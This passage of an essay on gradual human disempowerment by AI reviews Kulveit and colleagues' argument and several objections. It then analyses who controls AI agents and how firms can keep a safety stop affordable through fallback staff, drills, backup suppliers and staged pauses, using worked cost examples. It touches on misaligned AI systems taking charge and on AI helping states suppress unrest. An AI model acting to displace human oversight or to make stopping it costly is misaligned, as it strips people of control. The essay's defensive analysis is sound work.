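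The comparison only partly supports the claim. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Institutions can evidently outlast the dependence that helped create them, though nobody knows for how long.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why obvious remedies could backfire. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Rules that require human oversight reduce the benefits of AI, and the more they reduce them, the stronger the incentive to evade the rules. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but think people can still intervene.

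### Objections and replies

David Manheim agrees with much of this but doubts that it is new. People have long been losing influence to bureaucracies and corporations, which in his view were never well aligned with human interests but benefited people anyway. The reply is that AI removes a remaining safeguard. Until now, every organisation has had to keep some people healthy and willing enough to run it, and could do only what those people would agree to.

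Manheim answers that removing the last people from decisions would be harmful only if the AI systems that replaced them had the wrong goals, which he considers a traditional alignment failure at the end of a long process. He also says the paper never clearly explains how solving technical alignment would affect the problem, and he argues that keeping people in the loop won't help much if powerful, misaligned systems are already in charge.

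Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift even while each AI system follows its local instructions. This seems right if "aligned" means loyal to whoever deploys the system. If every firm's agents faithfully maximise its profits, each owner gets what they asked for, but workers still lose their bargaining power. Manheim's objection is stronger if "aligned" means caring about people in general, because such systems might refuse to take part. Developers mostly sell agents that do what the customer wants, so the first, weaker kind of alignment is more relevant for now.

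Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out politics. They describe feedback that makes matters worse but little that would slow the decline, and the society in their account moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. A bank can fail merely because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise set off movements, bans or conflicts long before the technology justified them. Jedlička calls such a break a *social singularity* and argues that the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI as well as from AI itself.

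This makes a smooth decline less likely. The paper does consider whether people would notice and resist, but it argues that money and political influence would work against them, and that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. Resistance also depends on leverage. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so it will be much less effective once agents can replace them.

Another objection is that organisations can never do without people. Farrell and Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, the third claim fails in its extreme form. But people could still lose much of their influence if an organisation that once needed 10,000 people needed only 50, because 50 people are much easier to keep happy.

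### How fast dependence can grow

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as a transformative technology but expect the pace of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by two of them, argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical work.

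If that is right, most organisations have time to decide which staff and skills to keep. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform. They think preserving every existing job or procedure would block benefits, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Industries come to depend on agents at different speeds. Regulators, unions and old equipment slow adoption in a hospital. Anthropic had few such obstacles, and the share of its research led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% in five months. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration there over the next year. Firms that do similar work, such as software companies, could become dependent nearly as fast.

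The argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on change being fast. A firm that loses one experienced clerk a year can end up as dependent on agents as one that dismisses ten at once, and may be less likely to notice. But slow change makes it easier to test a remedy and correct it.

### Whose control

When a few companies supply the models behind most agents, those companies can stop agents everywhere, but their customers mostly can't. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative, so one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. The claim that "humans remain in control" could therefore be true of a provider's executives but false of nearly everyone who relies on their product. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warned that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite.

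Concentration helps safety in one way, because a few providers can agree to stop their agents more easily than thousands can. But the more their customers depend on the agents, the more expensive a stop becomes. Suppose 10,000 firms use a provider's agents, and the provider discovers a fault that might cause €10 billion of harm. If a stop would cost each firm €50,000, the total is €500 million, and a 5% chance of the harm is enough to justify stopping. If the firms have let go the clerks who could take over the work, and each would lose €600,000, the total is €6 billion and the chance must be at least 60%. One firm that lets its clerks go barely changes the total, but if they all do, a safety stop becomes very hard to justify.

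The provider may also weigh these costs differently. It might ignore its customers' losses and stop too readily, or fear for its revenue and not stop when it should. Customers, regulators and the public can't tell which is happening if the provider withholds the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's. Giving a government the power to order a stop would shift some control to voters, but stopping would still cost €6 billion.

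### Keeping a stop affordable

The most direct remedy is to keep people who can take over the agents' work. In June 2017, malware disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that staff had handled about 80% of the normal volume by hand during the ten days it took to rebuild the systems. Manual work limited the damage, but the attack still cost the company up to $300 million. Maersk still employed people who knew the business, and a firm that had relied on agents for years might not.

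Suppose the invented firm can keep the cost of a stop at €50,000 by spending €300,000 a year on clerks and their software. In the year with four warnings, this saves €1.1 million. But in a year with a single 10% warning, the firm with clerks spends €350,000, while the firm without them ignores the warning and loses €100,000 on average. A firm that expects few warnings will therefore dismiss the clerks. If much of the harm would fall on others, a regulator may have to require some fallback capacity, as it requires banks to hold capital.

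Drills show whether the fallback works. Netflix runs software that switches off its own servers so that engineers discover weaknesses on an ordinary working day. The firm could switch off 20 of its agents for a day each quarter and have clerks do their work. This would keep the clerks in practice and let the firm measure the effects of stopping the agents instead of guessing them. However, experienced staff are harder to replace than servers, and a one-day drill won't reveal problems that take a week to appear.

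Alternative suppliers help if only one provider fails. In March 2000, a fire at a Philips chip factory in Albuquerque interrupted supplies to Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia quickly found other sources, but Ericsson had no alternative for some of its chips and lost about $400 million in sales. A firm could similarly keep a second company's agents ready for its most urgent payments, and send them a few real invoices each week to check that they still work. The backup won't help if both models share the same fault, or if a government halts them both.

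Staged shutdown means stopping a little at first, and more only if the evidence gets worse. American stock exchanges do this by pausing trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pausing again at 13%, and closing for the day at 20%. They paused four times in March 2020 and reopened each time. Researchers disagree about whether such pauses calm traders or make them rush to sell beforehand.

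Suppose the firm can pause for an hour at a cost of €5,000, which prevents any harm in the meantime and gives supervisors time to find out whether the warning is right. They order the full €600,000 stop only if it is. Pausing then costs €5,000 + €600,000*p* on average, compared with €1,000,000*p* for carrying on, so pausing is better whenever *p* is above 5,000/400,000, or 1.25%. The threshold for a full stop without an investigation was 60%.

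A pause helps only if the agents can restart cleanly and people can settle the question in an hour. It also can't help if a full stop would do more damage than the harm it prevents, because the firm would then keep the agents running even after confirming the warning. In that case the firm has to make a full stop less damaging, for instance by bringing back the clerks.
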